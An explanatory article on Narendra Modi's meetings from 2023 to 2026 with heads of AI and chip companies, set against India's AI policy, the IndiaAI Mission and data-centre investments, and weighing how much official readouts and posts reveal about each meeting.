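# Narendra Modi's meetings with the heads of AI companies

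## Modi's aims for AI and how his meetings are recorded

Narendra Modi has been prime minister of India since 2014. Since 2023 he has met the heads of several companies that build the most capable AI models or the chips that run them: Sam Altman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips; Sundar Pichai of Google; Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; and Arthur Mensch of the French company Mistral AI. Some of these were bilateral meetings with one company's head, while at other times he joined a group of executives at a roundtable or on stage. Nearly everything publicly known about their discussions comes from the participants.

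India has many software engineers, and its population of more than 1.4 billion makes it one of the largest potential markets for such companies. It is the second-largest contributor to AI projects on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026), a news agency report of a ministerial answer in parliament.

India lacks compute, the computing capacity for training and running AI. Companies train frontier models, the most capable ones available at a given time, on very large numbers of GPUs, processors that do many calculations at once. Most of the firms that own that many GPUs are American, and some are Chinese. To get good AI for India, Modi's government is therefore both bargaining with foreign companies and paying for an alternative at home.

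### The IndiaAI Mission

The home-grown alternative borrows from what Indian officials call digital public infrastructure, meaning shared, state-backed digital systems that private firms can build on. The best known, Aadhaar, gives residents an identity number linked to their fingerprints and iris scans. Another, UPI, moves money between accounts at different banks within seconds, and private payment apps, including Google's, run on it.

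The IndiaAI Mission, the government's funding programme for AI compute, models and skills, applies a similar idea to GPUs. Modi's cabinet approved it on 7 March 2024 with a budget of 10,371.92 crore rupees (about 104 billion rupees), or roughly $1.25 billion by the conversion in Analytics India Magazine's *Indian Govt Endorses IndiaAI Mission with ₹10371 Crore Funding*. Jitin Prasada, the junior minister for electronics and information technology, told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament, in December 2024 that the money covers five years. That is about $250 million a year, far less than any of the leading American companies spends on computing.

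PMIndia's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem*, on the prime minister's official website, lists the government's original promises. They included a public facility of 10,000 or more GPUs, money for Indian foundation models (large general-purpose models that others can adapt) and finance for start-ups. A year later, in March 2025, a paper from the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, reported that the first 10,000 GPUs were available and that the plan had grown to 18,693. The Bureau put this at nearly nine times the capacity of the Chinese model DeepSeek and about two-thirds of what ChatGPT ran on. The comparison is generous to India because a company can use all its GPUs for one model, while the Indian facility has to divide its GPUs among many users.

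In an answer in August 2026, Prasada said the government had approved 237 projects for subsidised compute and sanctioned 9.3 million GPU-hours, ANI reported. A GPU-hour is one GPU running for an hour, so about 1,060 GPUs running nonstop would supply that much in a year. Shared equally, that is four or five GPUs per project for a year, though the real allocations surely vary a great deal. The total counts hours the government has sanctioned, and researchers may have used fewer.

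The programme has made more progress on models. The government has picked 20 proposals to support, 12 for large models that handle several kinds of data, such as text and images, and eight for small language models. The applicants keep the intellectual property. Sarvam AI has launched language models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Gnani.AI has launched a speech-to-speech model, and Avataar AI has launched a video generator. As of August, the government had also issued a purchase order for a high-performance AI system for a data centre in Delhi, but the system was not yet working.

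The larger ambition is usually called sovereign AI, meaning models, data and compute that a country controls itself. In his answer, Prasada named "reducing dependence on overseas technologies" as one of the government's aims. This independence can be partial, as when an Indian start-up owns its model outright but trains it on chips that Nvidia designed. That reliance on foreign chips helps to explain why the cabinet has approved about twelve times the Mission's budget for chip-making, as reported in Business Today's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore* (2026). Foreign investment only partly fits the aim, because a data centre built by an American company adds compute on Indian soil but leaves that company in control of it.

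### From guidelines towards a law

At the end of 2025 Modi's ministers held that India needed no general AI law. Within a year they had changed their minds.

The earlier position rests on the India AI Governance Guidelines, which the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) released on 5 November 2025. A committee led by Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras drafted them. Most of its members were officials or policy advisers, but it also included a Microsoft researcher and a law firm partner. The Guidelines contain seven principles, recommendations in six areas, an action plan and practical advice for companies and regulators. At the launch, S. Krishnan, the ministry's most senior civil servant, described the approach as "using existing legislation wherever possible", according to Press Information Bureau's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines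 under IndiaAI Mission* (2025).

Six weeks later Prasada explained to the Rajya Sabha what this meant in practice. His answer, published in the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025), gives little support to that headline. The Guidelines create no independent audits, appeals process or oversight body. They leave enforcement to each sector's regulators under existing Indian laws, chiefly the Information Technology Act and the Digital Personal Data Protection Act. A company that ignored the Guidelines would be in legal trouble only if it also broke one of those laws. Prasada said that a "horizontal" AI law, one covering all sectors at once, was not required "at this stage".

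That stage ended on 8 October 2026, when Ashwini Vaishnaw, the cabinet minister for electronics and information technology, promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month. It would be mainly about safety, with deepfakes a particular worry. He still wanted industry to take primary responsibility for AI's risks. He also said that legislation alone could not govern AI and asked for a "techno-legal solution", a mix of law and technical tools, as reported in Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026).

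Two weeks later he went further and said the risks of AI had crossed a threshold that called for a law, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) pointed out that he set out no draft obligations and did not explain what had changed the government's view. He also urged the countries with the top three or four AI ecosystems to agree on shared principles for evaluating the technology. He presumably counts India among them, since the Indian government often cites a Stanford University ranking that puts India third.

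The consultation paper did not appear that month. On 6 December Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry blamed the delay on developments in advanced models. So at the end of 2026, India has guidelines that add no legal duties, and ministers say they want a law but have not yet described it.

### The Paris speech

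Modi gave his view of AI governance on 11 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris, which he co-chaired with the French president, Emmanuel Macron. PMIndia carries the full text of his speech. He first discussed bias, saying that an AI app asked to draw someone writing with their left hand will most likely draw a right-handed writer, because right-handers dominate the training data.

He then called for "collective global efforts to establish governance and standards". Governance, he said, was "not just about managing risks and rivalries" but also about promoting innovation and access for everyone, especially in the Global South (roughly, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America), where compute, talent, data and money are scarcest. On this reading, India's shortage of GPUs is a governance problem, and a foreign company that builds a data centre there is helping to solve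 it. The head of an AI company may instead use the word to mean safety tests and legal limits, so when Modi and a visitor both say they discussed responsible AI, they may have discussed different things.

Modi listed cyber security, disinformation and deepfakes as dangers. He was fairly relaxed about jobs, arguing that history shows technology changes work rather than abolishing it, so governments should invest in retraining. He wanted green power for AI's heavy energy use, and smaller, more efficient models. He told people who worry about machines becoming more intelligent than humans that only humans hold the key to their shared future. This does not really address their fear that humans will lose control of that future.

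The remedies he proposed were open-source systems, better data sets, and pooled resources and talent. He did not propose a treaty, a regulator or a testing regime. He offered other countries India's own experience. He said India had built its digital public infrastructure "at a very low cost" and called it part of the foundation of the country's national AI mission. He also said that India was building a large language model suited to its own diversity.

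### Readouts, posts and company statements

The Paris speech is public in full, so it can be compared with its shortened versions. One is a readout, a short official summary issued by one of the parties, titled *AI is writing the code for humanity in this century* (PMIndia, 2025). Modi's office also chose six extracts to publish on the social network X. In these he calls for global standards and for retraining workers, praises AI's promise for health, education and agriculture, and offers to share India's expertise. The extracts don't distort the speech, but they leave out what he said about compute, the Global South, energy and superhuman machines.

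There is no full text of a bilateral meeting, only readouts from the prime minister's office or the foreign ministry, posts on X by Modi and his visitors, and statements from the companies. These are decent evidence that a meeting took place, when, and with whom, since a false claim would be easy to expose. They are also good evidence of what each side wanted the public to associate with the meeting, but much poorer evidence of what anyone said.

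Prokerala's *PM Modi meets top CEOs, highlights tremendous opportunities in India* contains the official account of Mensch's meeting with Modi. The spokesperson of India's foreign ministry wrote that Mensch had expressed "strong interest" in working with India. Mensch may well have done so, but the words are the ministry's, and expressing interest doesn't commit a company to anything. A company statement deserves more weight when it includes a sum of money, a place and a date, because people can later check whether what it describes exists.

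It helps when both sides publish an account, because a topic that both mention probably came up. However, the two staffs may have agreed on the wording beforehand, which would make the second account weaker confirmation. If neither side mentions a topic, that is weak evidence either way, since perhaps nobody raised it or both sides preferred to keep it private.

Modi's meeting with Nikesh Arora on 24 November 2026 is a good example because it has so little surrounding context. Arora is chairman and chief executive of Palo Alto Networks, an American cybersecurity company, and was once chief business officer of Google. Palo Alto Networks is not known for building frontier models, so his position differs somewhat from Altman's or Amodei's.

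The news agency IANS reported the meeting the same evening in *Tech leader Nikesh Arora meets PM Modi, praises his 'grasp of technology'* (2026). Its account of the conversation comes entirely from Arora's post on X. Arora wrote that he was "consistently amazed" by Modi's grasp of technology and optimism about what AI could do for education, healthcare and the ease of doing business in India. He also wrote that Modi was "keen to understand" how AI could spread without putting safety or security at risk, and what harm bad actors could do with it. Arora added that he and his company looked forward to contributing to Modi's vision.

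Modi and Arora almost certainly met, and Arora wanted people to know that he admired his host. It is plausible that Modi asked about misuse, since he had raised cyber security in Paris and his minister had spent October talking about the risks of AI. But Arora, who sells protection against bad actors, could also have raised the subject. Six days before the meeting, as outages hit American banks, airlines and technology firms, he had warned that AI was making cyberattacks easier, according to Business Standard's *Tech outages no coincidence, AI making cyberattacks easier* (2026). Arora did not say in his post who brought up misuse or how long they discussed it.

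IANS quoted neither Modi nor his office. It did not report how long the meeting lasted, who else attended or who had asked for it, and it mentioned no contract, investment or promise beyond Arora's general goodwill. Arora's post does not mention Vaishnaw's consultation paper, which was by then more than two weeks overdue, though the head of a large security company might be expected to have opinions about it. Much of the rest of the IANS report summarises Arora's career, and it calls his company "the global leader in AI and cybersecurity".

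Further coverage does not fill these gaps. Free Press Journal's *'Amazed By His Grasp Of Technology'* (2026) carries the same story but credits it to IANS, so there is still only one witness, who has a stake in the matter.

### Meetings and shared appearances, 2023 to 2026

| Date | Person | Form of contact |
|---|---|---|
| 8 June 2023 | Sam Altman (OpenAI) | Bilateral meeting |
| 4 September 2023 | Jensen Huang (Nvidia) | Bilateral meeting |
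| September 2024 | Heads of technology companies | Roundtable in New York |
| 11 October 2025 | Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | Bilateral meeting |
| 14 October 2025 | Sundar Pichai (Google) | Conversation |
| 18 February 2026 | Sundar Pichai (Google) | Bilateral meeting |
| 19 February 2026 | Heads of AI companies | Shared stage |
| 20 February 2026 | Sam Altman (OpenAI) | Bilateral meeting |
| 18 June 2026 | Arthur Mensch (Mistral AI) | Bilateral meeting |
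| 24 November 2026 | Nikesh Arora (Palo Alto Networks) | Bilateral meeting |

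## Sam Altman's visits in 2023, 2025 and 2026

Sam Altman of OpenAI visited India in June 2023, February 2025 and February 2026. He had bilateral meetings with Modi in 2023 and 2026. In 2025 he met Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, but apparently not Modi. Over these years, according to OpenAI, India became the country with the most weekly ChatGPT users. Altman had called it "hopeless" to compete with OpenAI, but he later praised India's "leadership in sovereign AI".

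### The first meeting, June 2023

Altman stopped in Delhi on a tour that also included Israel, Jordan, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and South Korea. Before he met Modi, he said that countries such as India should back AI research that could improve public services like health care, and that "some nationally funded AI effort feels like a good idea" (Phartiyal, *OpenAI's Sam Altman says governments should back A.I. research*, 2023).

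Modi and Altman met on 8 June 2023. Modi described the meeting in a single post, which his personal website, narendramodi.in, reproduces in *CEO of OpenAI, Sam Altman calls on PM* (2023). He thanked Altman for an "insightful conversation" and said AI had vast potential for India's technology sector, especially among the young. He welcomed "all collaborations that can accelerate our digital transformation". He named no project and did not mention regulation.

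Altman said rather more in a session at IIIT Delhi, a technical university. According to Free Press Journal's *AI's Potential In Enhancing India's Tech Ecosystem Vast*, he said that they had discussed the opportunities in front of India and what the country should do about AI. Then he turned to harms: "We also felt the need to think about global regulation". The "we" could mean both men or only OpenAI, so it is weak evidence that Modi agreed. Altman probably did raise the subject, since he was pressing it in public on the same trip. At an event in Delhi organised by The Economic Times, an Indian business newspaper, he said that countries should sit down together and regulate AI, especially the technology giants, as reported in Inc42's *Why Did The Father Of ChatGPT Say Humans Aren't Special?*

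Altman told the IIIT audience that OpenAI was regulating itself for the time being and had spent almost eight months making sure its GPT model was safe enough to release. He thought self-regulation was important but did not want the world "left entirely in the hands of the companies". He also said the first thing he would do in India was fund start-ups, but he did not give a sum or a date.

Two weeks later Altman was a guest at the White House state dinner for Modi. *OpenAI makes first India hire* (Phartiyal, 2024) reports that the company's first hire in India, in April 2024, was a head of public policy to deal with the government.

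### The "hopeless" remark

Altman's best-known remark about India came at the Economic Times event. Rajan Anandan, a venture capitalist who once ran Google's business in India, asked whether Altman saw room for an Indian start-up to build foundation models. He then asked, in Analytics Drift's wording, where a team with "three super-smart engineers" and $10 million each, rather than $100 million, could build something substantial.

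Altman answered that it was "totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models" and that they shouldn't try, but that it was their job to try anyway. He said he believed both things. *'Taken out of context'* (Dixit, 2023) gives the full exchange.

C. P. Gurnani, then head of the IT services company Tech Mahindra, posted that Altman thought it "pretty hopeless for Indian companies" to compete, and added "CHALLENGE ACCEPTED". Altman replied on 10 June that people had taken his remark out of context, because the question had been about competing with OpenAI on a budget of $10 million. He wrote that the better question was what an Indian start-up could do that nobody had done before, and that he was confident Indian founders could find an answer, to which Gurnani replied "Point taken".

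Altman's defence is mostly fair. Anandan had named a very small budget, and Altman would presumably have given an American team with the same money the same answer. But Anandan had also asked more broadly whether there were any openings for Indian foundation models. Altman suggested none and discussed only competing directly with OpenAI. He also had an obvious interest in discouraging competitors, though that doesn't make him wrong about the cost.

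Business Today (2023) reported that Anandan thanked Altman for being clear, said 5,000 years of history had taught him never to underestimate the Indian entrepreneur, and wrote, "We do intend to try". Anand Mahindra, whose business group includes Tech Mahindra, later defended Altman, saying people had misunderstood him.

### The minister's plan, February 2025

Altman returned on 5 February 2025 and held a public conversation with Vaishnaw, hosted by OpenAI. Reports of the day describe no meeting with Modi. News On AIR's *Union Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw and OpenAI CEO discuss strategy* (2025), from the state broadcaster, would very likely have mentioned one. It refers to Modi only in reporting Vaishnaw's remarks that the prime minister had guided the government to democratise technology and that Altman appreciated his vision.

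Altman and Modi seem unlikely to have met in India later in 2025, because Altman said in February 2026 that he had last been there "a little over a year ago". Both men went to the Paris summit the week after Altman's Delhi visit, but neither seems to have announced a meeting there.

Vaishnaw wrote on X that he and Altman had a "super cool discussion" of India's plan to create "the entire AI stack – GPUs, model, and apps", according to Mandayam in *OpenAI's Altman meets with India IT minister to discuss country's AI plans*. By Vaishnaw's account, OpenAI was willing to work with India on all three, but no contract followed that day. On the same tour, Altman had made deals with SoftBank in Japan and Kakao in South Korea.

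The government had set out the details a week earlier. Besides the IndiaAI Mission's 18,693 GPUs, it wanted an Indian foundation model to compete with ChatGPT and DeepSeek R1. It also promised a subsidy to bring computing below 100 rupees (about $1.16) an hour, compared with the usual $2.50 to $3, according to Business Today's *'India incredibly important market for AI'* (2025).

Vaishnaw told Altman that India could build a good AI model cheaply, just as it had sent a mission to the Moon for a fraction of what other countries spent. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because low engineering salaries help to make Indian space missions cheap, while much of the cost of training a large model goes on chips, which India has to import at world prices.

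DeepSeek was better evidence for his case. Its success had shaken American technology shares the week before, and Vaishnaw had publicly praised its frugality. Business Today put the cost of R1 at under $6 million. That widely repeated figure covers only the final training run of R1's base model, not earlier experiments or the purchase of chips. Even so, DeepSeek had come close to the best American models for much less money than most people thought possible.

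Altman had good reasons to be agreeable. India was by then OpenAI's second-biggest market, and he said its users there had tripled in a year. The company also faced several copyright lawsuits there. It responded that it used only publicly available data and questioned whether Indian courts had jurisdiction. Founders of Indian start-ups asked him at a closed-door meeting for lower, India-specific prices, according to Inc42's *India Should Be One Of The Leaders Of AI Revolution*.

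Altman said publicly that India should be among the countries leading in AI. He also said that people had perhaps taken his 2023 remark out of context. Storyboard18 reported that he had made it at a particular moment in the scaling of models, and that he still thought it expensive to stay at the frontier of pre-trained models. (Pre-training is the first and usually most expensive stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text.) But the outlook had changed for small models and for reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. TelecomTalk quoted him as saying that these were "still not cheap" to train, "but it is doable".

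He expected the cost of AI to fall tenfold in a year, according to Outlook Business' *Sam Altman In India*. On cyber security, he said the technology would have good and bad effects, but "we have to go ahead anyway". Reports of this visit hardly mention global regulation, which was so prominent in 2023.

### The second meeting, February 2026

Altman's third trip was for the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. In his speech on 19 February, he said that more than 100 million people in India used ChatGPT every week and that more than a third of them were students. He praised "India's leadership in sovereign AI", mentioning infrastructure and small language models, according to Free Press Journal's *PM Modi Meets OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2026). He also argued for broad access to AI, safety measures and some form of international oversight. The same day, he joined Modi and other executives on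 stage, where he and Dario Amodei did not hold hands, as Jett and Perlo noted in *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* (2026).

On 20 February 2026, Modi received Altman at Hyderabad House, where the government hosts foreign visitors. Modi called it "a very good meeting indeed". He wrote that India was making immense strides in AI and invited the world "to invest in our talented youth", according to PMINDIA's readout (2026).

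Altman's post was about OpenAI's business. He wrote that India was the fastest-growing market for Codex, the company's coding agent, and that weekly users there had quadrupled in two weeks. He didn't give the starting number, and a small user base can quadruple quickly. Speaking later, he praised Modi's wish to "democratise" AI and to balance this with making sure that everyone benefits and that "we get to mitigate the risks" (NDTV, *Love His Vision On AI*, 2026).

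Modi's published statements from 2023 and 2026 are about young people, collaboration and investment. Only Altman mentioned risks, and he did so both times. Modi had talked about deepfakes and cyber security in Paris, so he may well have raised them privately with Altman, but if so, his office did not publicise it.

### Users, offices and a data centre

Two days before the second meeting, OpenAI announced a package of projects called OpenAI for India. OpenAI (2026) said it would be the first customer of HyperVault, the data-centre business of Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), India's largest IT company, starting with 100 megawatts of capacity that could grow to 1 gigawatt "over time". The Tata group planned to give ChatGPT to its employees over several years, beginning with hundreds of thousands at TCS. OpenAI also promised more than 100,000 ChatGPT licences for students and staff at Indian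 institutions, and offices in Mumbai and Bengaluru by the end of 2026, in addition to its New Delhi office.

The 100 megawatts would be a large addition to India's compute. A modern AI chip draws very roughly two kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, so the site could run about 50,000 of them, compared with the 18,693 in the government's own plan. OpenAI presented the project as "sovereign AI infrastructure". Tata, an Indian company, would own the data centre, but OpenAI would still control the models. Indian customers' data could stay in the country, which matters for government work.

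In September 2026, HyperVault said it had secured 264 acres in Hyderabad for a campus of up to 1 gigawatt, on which it and its partners expected to spend up to 700 billion rupees. It will build in phases as customers need the space, according to The Pioneer's *TCS's HyperVault to build Rs 70,000 Cr AI data centre in Hyderabad* (2026). TCS and the investment firm TPG had committed up to 180 billion rupees to HyperVault, about a quarter of the expected maximum, according to Hart's *AI Hardware Hub Powers 1GW Campus in Hyderabad* (2026), an article on a small trade site. The article gives June 2028 as the target for opening. The Pioneer's report does not name OpenAI as a customer of the Hyderabad campus, so OpenAI's first 100 megawatts might be somewhere else. In November, press reports still described that capacity as planned.

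The offices had not visibly progressed either. 凤凰网's *印度ChatGPT周活跃反超美国，登顶全球最大用户市场* (2026), a Chinese news report of 4 November, still listed the Mumbai and Bengaluru offices as planned. But OpenAI did hire Prabhjeet Singh, the head of Uber in India, as its first managing director for the country from September. His work includes dealing with regulators, according to IANS' *Uber India President Prabhjeet Singh Joins OpenAI as India MD* (2026).

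ChatGPT has grown much faster. In early November Singh told The Economic Times that India had passed the United States in weekly users and that its number had doubled since January. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT's Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026) noted that he gave no total. If the January figure was close to the 100 million announced in February, India would now have around 200 million weekly users, but OpenAI has not confirmed this. Altman repeated the claim that India ranks first, according to Madhyamam's *India Beats US in ChatGPT Users* (2026), a report in Malayalam.

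Low prices drove much of ChatGPT's growth in India. In August 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Go, a plan costing under $5 a month, and it then gave a free year to Indians who signed up from 4 November 2025 (杨, 2026, *OpenAI：印度反超美国，成 ChatGPT 最大消费者市场*). The first of those free years ended in the week of Singh's interview. Singh said that OpenAI's challenge was now to turn users into paying subscribers, but he did not say how many Indians pay.

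### How far Altman changed his mind

Altman's position on regulation in 2026 was close to his position in 2023. He wanted international rules both times, and in September 2026 he also backed a call for slower development of frontier models. The 2025 visit looks like an exception, though the reporters there were mainly interested in cost and DeepSeek and may have left out what he said about safety. In the accounts of his visits, he did not ask for an Indian AI law. Until October 2026 Modi's ministers did not want one either, so the subject was easy for both sides.

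Altman's view of Indian models changed less than the headlines suggest. He has not withdrawn his claim that a small team cannot match OpenAI at the frontier, and he repeated a milder version of it in 2025. He did begin to praise India's infrastructure, applications and work on smaller models. Both views can be true if costs fall as fast as he said. If they fell tenfold each year, a model that cost $100 million to build in 2023 would cost about $1 million two years later. A start-up with $10 million could then easily afford to match the 2023 frontier, but not the new one.

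Cheaper models best explain the substance of the change in what Altman said. He gave this reason himself, and the timing fits, since he spoke about two weeks after DeepSeek released R1. India's own progress can't explain much of what he said in 2025, when the government had a week-old plan and no model to show. It better explains his praise in 2026, because Sarvam AI had launched language models by then.

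Commercial interest probably explains Altman's warmth. By 2025 India was OpenAI's second-largest market, and he was speaking in front of a minister whose government he needed. His lawyers were also disputing the authority of Indian courts at the time. Praising small Indian models carried little risk for him because they did not threaten OpenAI's most advanced products. A year later OpenAI was itself selling "sovereign" infrastructure, so it had a direct interest in India's wish for its own AI.

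## Jensen Huang, Sundar Pichai and investment in chips and data centres

Jensen Huang had been recommending sovereign AI to India for years before OpenAI began offering the country "sovereign" infrastructure in 2026. Huang led the chip designer Nvidia until 12 November 2026, when he resigned as president, chief executive and board member with immediate effect. Nvidia gave no reason in its announcement and made Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, interim chief executive. Four days before he resigned, the board said independent directors would look into reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him, according to Business Standard's *From Reliance to Sarvam, Nvidia sits at the heart of India's AI* (2026).

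### Huang's meetings with Modi

By Huang's account, Modi took an early interest in AI. At an Nvidia event in Mumbai in October 2024, Huang said that Modi had asked him "about six years ago" to address the cabinet on the subject. He said the request surprised him because no national leader had asked him to do that before. Republic World's *'First Time Any Government Leader...'* reports the story but not what Huang told the ministers. The event was a good occasion to compliment Modi, because Huang was speaking on stage to Mukesh Ambani, the chairman of Reliance Industries, with whom he struck a partnership on AI infrastructure that day (Rai, 2024, *Nvidia's Huang teams with Asia's richest man on Blackwell AI hub*).

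Huang and Modi held a bilateral meeting at the prime minister's residence in New Delhi on 4 September 2023. Modi wrote that they had "talked at length about the rich potential India offers" in AI, and that Huang was upbeat about India's talented youth, according to narendramodi.in's *Mr. Jensen Huang, the CEO of Nvidia meets PM* (2023). Nvidia called it their second meeting, but its account of the conversation only quoted Modi's post, so it does not independently confirm what was said. The company also described Huang's dinner with Indian researchers and its business in India, where it then had more than 3,800 employees.

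Neither side announced an investment that evening. Four days later, Nvidia announced AI partnerships with Reliance and the Tata group. Companies don't negotiate such deals in four days, so the meeting almost certainly didn't start them, though it was a good introduction to them.

Huang and Sundar Pichai of Google attended Modi's roundtable in New York on 22 September 2024, along with more than a dozen other executives. They discussed AI, quantum computing, biotechnology and semiconductors. Afterwards Huang praised Modi's eagerness to learn about technology, and Pichai said Modi had pressed the companies to design and make more in India. Because so many companies attended, nobody can trace a particular investment to the roundtable.

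Huang was due back in February 2026 for the AI summit in New Delhi but cancelled two days before it opened. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Cancels Visit to India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that Nvidia first cited "unforeseen circumstances" and sent a delegation under Jay Puri, an executive vice-president. NDTV's *Caught A Bug After Weeks Of Travel* (2026) reports that Nvidia's managing director for South Asia later said Huang had caught a bug after three straight weeks of travel. Nothing public contradicts that explanation.

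Huang's praise remained useful to Modi's party. In September 2026 Kiren Rijiju, a cabinet minister, shared a video of Huang calling India "one of the world's leading IT industries" at a G20 ministerial meeting. Rijiju added that "some Indian Politicians need to hear this", a jibe at the opposition during a row over economic growth, according to Hindustan Times' *'Need to hear'* (2026).

### "Export data to import intelligence"

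Huang's best-known line about India is that it should not "export data to import intelligence", which he credits to Modi. In Mumbai, Huang said that on his last visit he had explained to Modi why AI infrastructure was essential, and that Modi had replied with this line and said that India should manufacture its own AI. The Mainstream (2024) has a fuller version, in which Modi also said that India should not export flour to import bread.

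In Nvidia's own report of the event, however, Huang gives this advice himself. "It makes complete sense that India should manufacture its own AI," he said, before adding the line about data. He may well have said it twice, once quoting Modi and once as his own opinion. Modi could easily have said something similar, since it matches his government's policy, but Huang is the only source for the attribution. Huang also had a commercial interest in presenting the argument as Modi's, because Nvidia sells AI chips.

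Nvidia gains a lot if countries accept that case. A government that wants AI made at home needs data centres full of GPUs, and Nvidia designs most of the good ones. If India rents computing from American cloud companies, Nvidia still sells chips, but to a few very large buyers that bargain hard and increasingly design their own. Huang said in 2024 that India was a small part of Nvidia's revenue, "but our hopes are large".

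In August 2026 Nvidia forecast growth of about 70 per cent for the next year and said that supply was the limit, while Indian founders were struggling to buy GPUs, Business Standard reported. Nvidia could therefore have sold India's chips to other customers. Its interest in India is mostly long-term, because it wants more buyers who depend less on the American cloud companies.

The argument may be sound even though it helps Nvidia sell chips. A foreign company can cut off access to a model over the internet in a day, whereas chips in an Indian data centre go on working. This is a better reason to own compute than the comparison with flour, which is poor because a country that exports its data still has the data. Governments can also intervene quickly. In 2025, American export controls on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China, led the company to take a $4.5 billion charge.

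The same episode shows the limit of Huang's advice, because India can own its GPUs and still need the US government's permission to buy the next generation. Even Sarvam AI relies on American companies for more than chips. In August 2026 it received Nvidia's first investment in an Indian company, and it uses Google's Gemma models, according to Dhruvaraj (2026) in *Google’s $15 billion Vizag AI hub to support local AI services*.

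### Yotta's 20,736 GPUs

Despite Huang's absence in February 2026, Yotta Data Services, an Indian data-centre company, announced a single cluster of 20,736 Nvidia Blackwell Ultra GPUs that month. By comparison, the IndiaAI Mission had about 38,000 GPUs by then. Yotta put the investment at over $2 billion. Nvidia's cloud business would use part of the cluster under a four-year deal worth more than $1 billion. Nvidia is thus both Yotta's supplier and one of its main customers, and some of the cluster's computing power may serve users outside India.

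Yotta expected the cluster to be live by August. Ruchica S (2026), in *Nvidia After Jensen Huang. Are India’s AI Chip Deals on Track?*, followed what happened to the date:

| When | What the companies expected |
|---|---|
| February 2026 | Cluster live by August |
| May 2026 | Delivery on 30 September |
| Later in 2026 | First deliveries in mid-October, all chips deployed by the end of November |

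The May date came from Yotta and its infrastructure partner, Gorilla Technology, and the last date came from Gorilla's chief executive. The dates refer to different milestones, and a chip can arrive weeks before anyone can use it, but the delay is at least three months. On 8 September, after the first target had passed, Gorilla Technology (2026) announced that the programme was moving into "physical execution", which suggests that most of the installation remained.

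The end of November has now passed too. Yotta does not seem to have said how many of the chips have arrived, how many are running or how many are available for customers to book. The cluster may be complete, partly working or not yet installed. Delays of a few months are common in such projects and don't mean that this one will fail. But any total for India that included the 20,736 GPUs in February included chips that were only planned.

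In August Yotta's chief executive, Sunil Gupta, said the company was "in the process of ordering" 50,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin GPUs for about $7.5 billion, plus 45,000 more Blackwell chips, according to Business Standard's *Yotta to order 50K Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs* (2026). The new chips would go into a 120-megawatt data centre in Delhi between May and August 2027. At roughly two kilowatts a chip, that site could run about 60,000 of them, so many of the 95,000 would have to go elsewhere. By then AMI Intelligence, a company in Hyderabad, had placed a much smaller but binding order for 9,000 Vera Rubin chips.

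Sovereign AI is expensive at these prices. Yotta's figure works out at $150,000 for each Vera Rubin GPU, including networking. At that price, the entire five-year budget of the IndiaAI Mission would buy about 8,000 GPUs. In the same week, Amazon said it would deploy another 2 million high-end Nvidia GPUs in 2027 and 2028.

### Pichai's conversations with Modi

Sundar Pichai grew up in India, and his company, Google, has much broader interests there than Nvidia. When he and Modi spoke online on 16 October 2023, they discussed AI along with laptop manufacturing, payments and a new finance-technology centre in Gujarat. Modi encouraged Google to make AI tools available in Indian languages and to work on AI for good governance, according to PMO India's *PM Modi & Sundar Pichai discussed expanding electronics manufacturing ecosystem in India* (2023). Google was already working on languages through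 an initiative covering 100 of them, which Modi acknowledged.

Modi and Pichai met in Paris in February 2025, around the AI Action Summit, and Pichai posted that they had discussed the opportunities AI would bring to India. On 14 October 2025 Google announced a $15 billion AI hub in Visakhapatnam, a port in the south-eastern state of Andhra Pradesh, and Pichai posted that he had spoken with Modi to share the plans. Modi replied that this "multi-faceted investment", including gigawatt-scale data centres, matched his vision of a developed India, according to News On AIR's *PM Modi Hails Launch of Google AI Hub in Visakhapatnam* (2025). Google also used the words "multi-faceted investment" and "gigawatt scale" in its announcement, and said that the project fits Modi's vision. Either the two staffs prepared the messages together or Modi's office borrowed from Google's text.

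Pichai's plan was already finished when he shared it, so the conversation did not cause the investment. Earlier contacts could have helped, and a company spending billions would want to know that the prime minister approved. But Google's public reasons for choosing the city are practical. In Gulf News' *Why Google’s massive $15b AI data centre in India has sparked protests* (2026), Alexander Smith, Google's head of infrastructure and energy for the Asia-Pacific region, listed nearby users, talent, the potential for clean energy, local partnerships and a coastline suited to undersea cables.

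Modi and Pichai met in person in Delhi on 18 February 2026. According to PMO India's *Google CEO meets PM*, Modi wrote that they had talked about India's work in AI and how Google could work with "our talented students and professionals". IANS's *Google aiming to infuse AI at all levels in India* (2026) reports an equally general message from Pichai. Google had already announced its largest investment in India by then.

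### The Visakhapatnam project

Google's $15 billion investment in India runs from 2026 to 2030, an average of $3 billion a year. Google's *Our First AI Hub in India, Powered by a $15 Billion Investment* names two partners: AdaniConneX, a data-centre company part-owned by the Indian billionaire Gautam Adani's group, and the telecoms company Airtel. The plan includes a data-centre campus with "gigawatt-scale compute capacity", power lines, clean energy and storage, and a landing point for several undersea cables.

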